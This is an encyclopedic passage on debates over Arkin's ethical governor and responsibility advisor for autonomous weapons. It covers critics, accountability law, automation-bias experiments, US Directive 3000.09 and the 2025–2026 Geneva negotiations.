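Arkin's first critics mostly attacked the whole architecture, especially the ethical governor. If they are right, people who use the advisor are accepting responsibility for a machine that nobody should deploy. From 2015, the debate turned to the advisor itself and what a person's acceptance of responsibility achieves.

### The military's interest in a weak governor

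Arkin named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, called the comparison dangerously misleading. Matthias argued that a steam engine's owner wants its governor to work, while the designers and operators of an armed robot want to win, and a working governor will sometimes get in their way. He concluded that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

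Matthias gave more detail in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. He argued that moral rules are supposed to be impartial, so a robot that followed them would occasionally favor the enemy, which no military wants. He also objected that the military writes the rules of engagement in secret and pays the programmers, and that outsiders cannot read the code. He wanted independent third parties to build the moral components and the public to be able to inspect them.

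The two-person rule and the notices to outside authorities answer part of this, because they make it hard to override the governor secretly during a mission. But the operator and the superior serve the same military, so requiring both does not bring in anyone with different interests. The notices reach people with other interests, but only after an override. A military that wanted a weak governor could get one without overrides by writing broad rules of engagement, lowering the certainty required before firing, or rating more targets as highly important. The advisor would then present the result to the operator as the mission's approved constraints.

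Still, militaries have their own reasons to want restraint. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the US defense secretary in a letter that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace if an autonomous weapon killed allied troops or local civilians. He wrote because the president had ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to rapid deployment, so the pressure Matthias described is also real. Matthias's "impossible" is too strong, but an independent review of the constraints before launch would answer his objection better than any rule about overrides.

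Matthias also told Reisener and Lehr that rules of engagement contradict themselves. His example was the rules for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, which Matthias read as covering airliners. The governor can resolve this contradiction because it checks prohibitions before obligations. It would hold fire if someone had encoded the protection of civilians as a prohibition and the robot recognized the aircraft as an airliner.

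### Telling civilians from combatants

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, worried mainly that robots could not tell civilians from combatants. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that they lacked good enough sensing, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to handle unforeseen situations. Better cameras would not supply the definition, since the laws of war define a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant.

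Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a similar case and called for a ban in *Losing Humanity* (2012). They imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could understand what was happening, whereas a robot might register two armed people and a third running toward it.

This objection applies to the whole architecture. If the robot mistakes the mother for a combatant, the governor correctly applies its rules to false information, and the robot follows the rules that the advisor got someone to accept.

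Arkin largely agreed with Human Rights Watch that the technology of the time was not ready, but they disagreed about what might become possible. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* listed target discrimination and the recognition of people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" that remained. He still expected robots to outdo soldiers eventually, at least in narrow and well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He backed a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, but opposed an outright ban as premature because research had not yet settled whether such robots could protect civilians better than soldiers do.

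Machine vision has improved enormously since then, mostly through neural networks, and its reliance on them weakens Arkin's original answer to the responsibility gap. He kept such networks out of the governor's rules, but the governor applies those rules to what the robot perceives, and software that recognizes vehicles or people now usually relies on a trained network. An operator can read the rule about cultural landmarks but not the millions of numerical weights that determine whether the robot classifies a building as one, so the gap that Arkin closed in the rules reappears in the robot's perception. Testing can narrow it by measuring how often the network errs in given conditions, and an operator could reasonably accept responsibility for using a robot with a known error rate, but none of the prototype's five steps displays that rate.

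### What a court could do with a signature

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that neither criminal nor civil law would usually hold the people behind an autonomous weapon accountable. A court could convict an operator who sent out a robot to kill civilians, but it would struggle to convict one who meant to hit lawful targets if the robot went wrong, because that operator would lack the required criminal state of mind.

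Command responsibility is hard to apply to a robot's actions. Commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a robot cannot form criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which the commander could be liable, and the commander may have had no warning of what it would do. Civil claims are also difficult, because US law shields the military from most suits over combat and protects contractors that built a weapon to government specifications without misleading the government.

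This objection applies directly to the advisor, because typing a name changes none of these rules. Criminal guilt depends on what people did and knew, so nobody can become guilty just by agreeing to accept guilt. The advisor could still provide evidence, and what it disclosed would matter more to a court than the signature. Suppose it warned an operator that the robot had mistaken farm trucks for military ones, and the operator launched it near a village anyway. A prosecutor could use the warning to argue that the operator was reckless. If the screens contained no such warning, the same record would help the defense.

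Accountability can also take forms other than punishment. A military can discipline or dismiss an officer without a war crimes trial, and a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty.

### Agreeing in advance to take the blame

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that someone whom the law cannot reach might still be morally answerable. They agreed with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but thought he had overlooked one candidate, a person of sufficiently high standing who agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do. That person could be responsible for a particular killing even if only the agreement connects them to it. Champagne and Tonkens called this "blank check" responsibility and described it as an exchange in which the person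 enjoys the prestige of high office and gives up some control over what they must answer for.

Their argument supports the principle behind the advisor but suggests that the prototype has the wrong person accept responsibility. It records the name of whoever launches the mission. That may be a junior operator who has little prestige to trade and could be punished for refusing, and who therefore hardly accepts freely. A general or a minister can refuse more easily and has the power not to deploy the robots.

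Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard reached a different conclusion in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They argued that responsibility is meaningful only if it is fair to assign it to the person and that person accepts it as a judgment of their own moral character. Because autonomous weapons are unpredictable, anyone who accepts responsibility in advance is hoping that unforeseen harm never happens, which Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit. They thought this gambit was justified for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

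The main question is whether people can fairly be blamed for harm just because they freely agreed to take the blame, or whether they must also have been able to foresee it. If tests in open desert show that a robot misidentifies one target in a thousand, a commander who sends it into the desert accepts a known risk and can fairly be held to that. It is also fair to blame a commander who sends it into a city, where it hasn't been tested, for guessing that it will work there. Blame is harder to justify when a robot passes thorough and relevant tests and then fails in a way nobody had imagined. Taddeo and Blanchard have the better argument in that case. A promise to take the blame can oblige someone to apologize, pay compensation or resign, but it cannot make them guilty of wrongdoing.

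### Understanding, or just someone to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. An advisor that collects a name before every mission could make this routine, because investigators would have someone to blame before they knew what had gone wrong.

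The defense is that the advisor also informs the person who signs, but this works only if people read the screens. Evidence from ordinary software is discouraging. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required handing over a first-born child as payment. Trained operators authorizing lethal force have far better reasons to read carefully, but they would also see similar screens on every mission. The advisor could instead test them, for example with a question about what the robot would do in a situation from the mission.

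Understanding the orders would not be enough if operators then deferred to the robot during the mission. The tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence is called automation bias. Alan Wagner, one of the advisor's designers, later helped Colin Holbrook and colleagues measure this kind of deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants, who knew the robot might be wrong, could change their minds. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%, no better than chance.

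False labels did not sway the Australian cadets whom Dobos and colleagues tested. This difference may be because the cadets could watch the stranger while deciding, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown image. An operator supervising a distant robot may be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Neither experiment included an acknowledgment screen, so nobody yet knows whether accepting responsibility beforehand makes people more willing to contradict a machine.

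### Later versions of the idea

No military is publicly known to have fielded the advisor. Arkin described his laboratory's work as "baby-steps" and did not claim that it was ready for use.

The idea of accepting responsibility before a mission has reappeared in other forms. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modeled on the documents in which patients specify what treatment they want if they become unable to choose. Commanders would deliberate beforehand and authorize what a weapon may do when human attention would fail because events move too fast or an operation lasts too long. Arkin's plan similarly put the main human decision before launch. The medical comparison is imperfect because patients bear the consequences of their own directives, whereas the civilians a weapon might wrongly kill have no say in the commander's.

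An article on The Cove, a professional development website of the Australian Army, discusses command responsibility when algorithms help choose targets. It ends by offering five draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. Written procedures are easier to adopt than new software, but a unit in a hurry can skip them. With Arkin's advisor, the governor keeps the weapons disabled until someone has accepted the mission.

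### United States policy

The US rules also rely mainly on people and procedures. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.

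The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

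These officials have the high standing that Champagne and Tonkens wanted, but they approve a type of weapon rather than a mission, and they do not agree to answer for everything the weapon later does. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that distinguishes their actions from the system's. Its policy section does not require operators to accept responsibility by name before a launch.

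Whether a weapon gets the senior review depends on how the Pentagon classifies it, because weapons with only semi-autonomous modes do not need that review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) pointed to continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Gallego asked what would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December.

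Congress may also add requirements. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a bill approved by a Senate panel would spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records would complement the advisor's, which can establish what an operator accepted, because an investigator would also need to know why the robot picked that target.

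### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Under the December 2025 draft from the convention's expert group (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025), states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about such weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft would also require states to train operators and the chain of command, and to limit automation bias as far as possible.

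Arkin and Sparrow could both accept that principle. Arkin wrote that a human must always ultimately bear responsibility, and Sparrow ruled out blaming the machine. But it does not follow that there is always a human it would be fair to blame. Campaigners want conditions that would make it fair. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for restoring a deleted passage that required a weapon's effects to be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. Without that requirement, a military could ask operators to answer for a system that nobody can explain to them.

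ThePrint reported in March 2026 that other governments, including the United States and Russia, opposed new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. The experts adopted their final report in September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report understated the progress made but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty.

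Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 member states could not agree in November on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.
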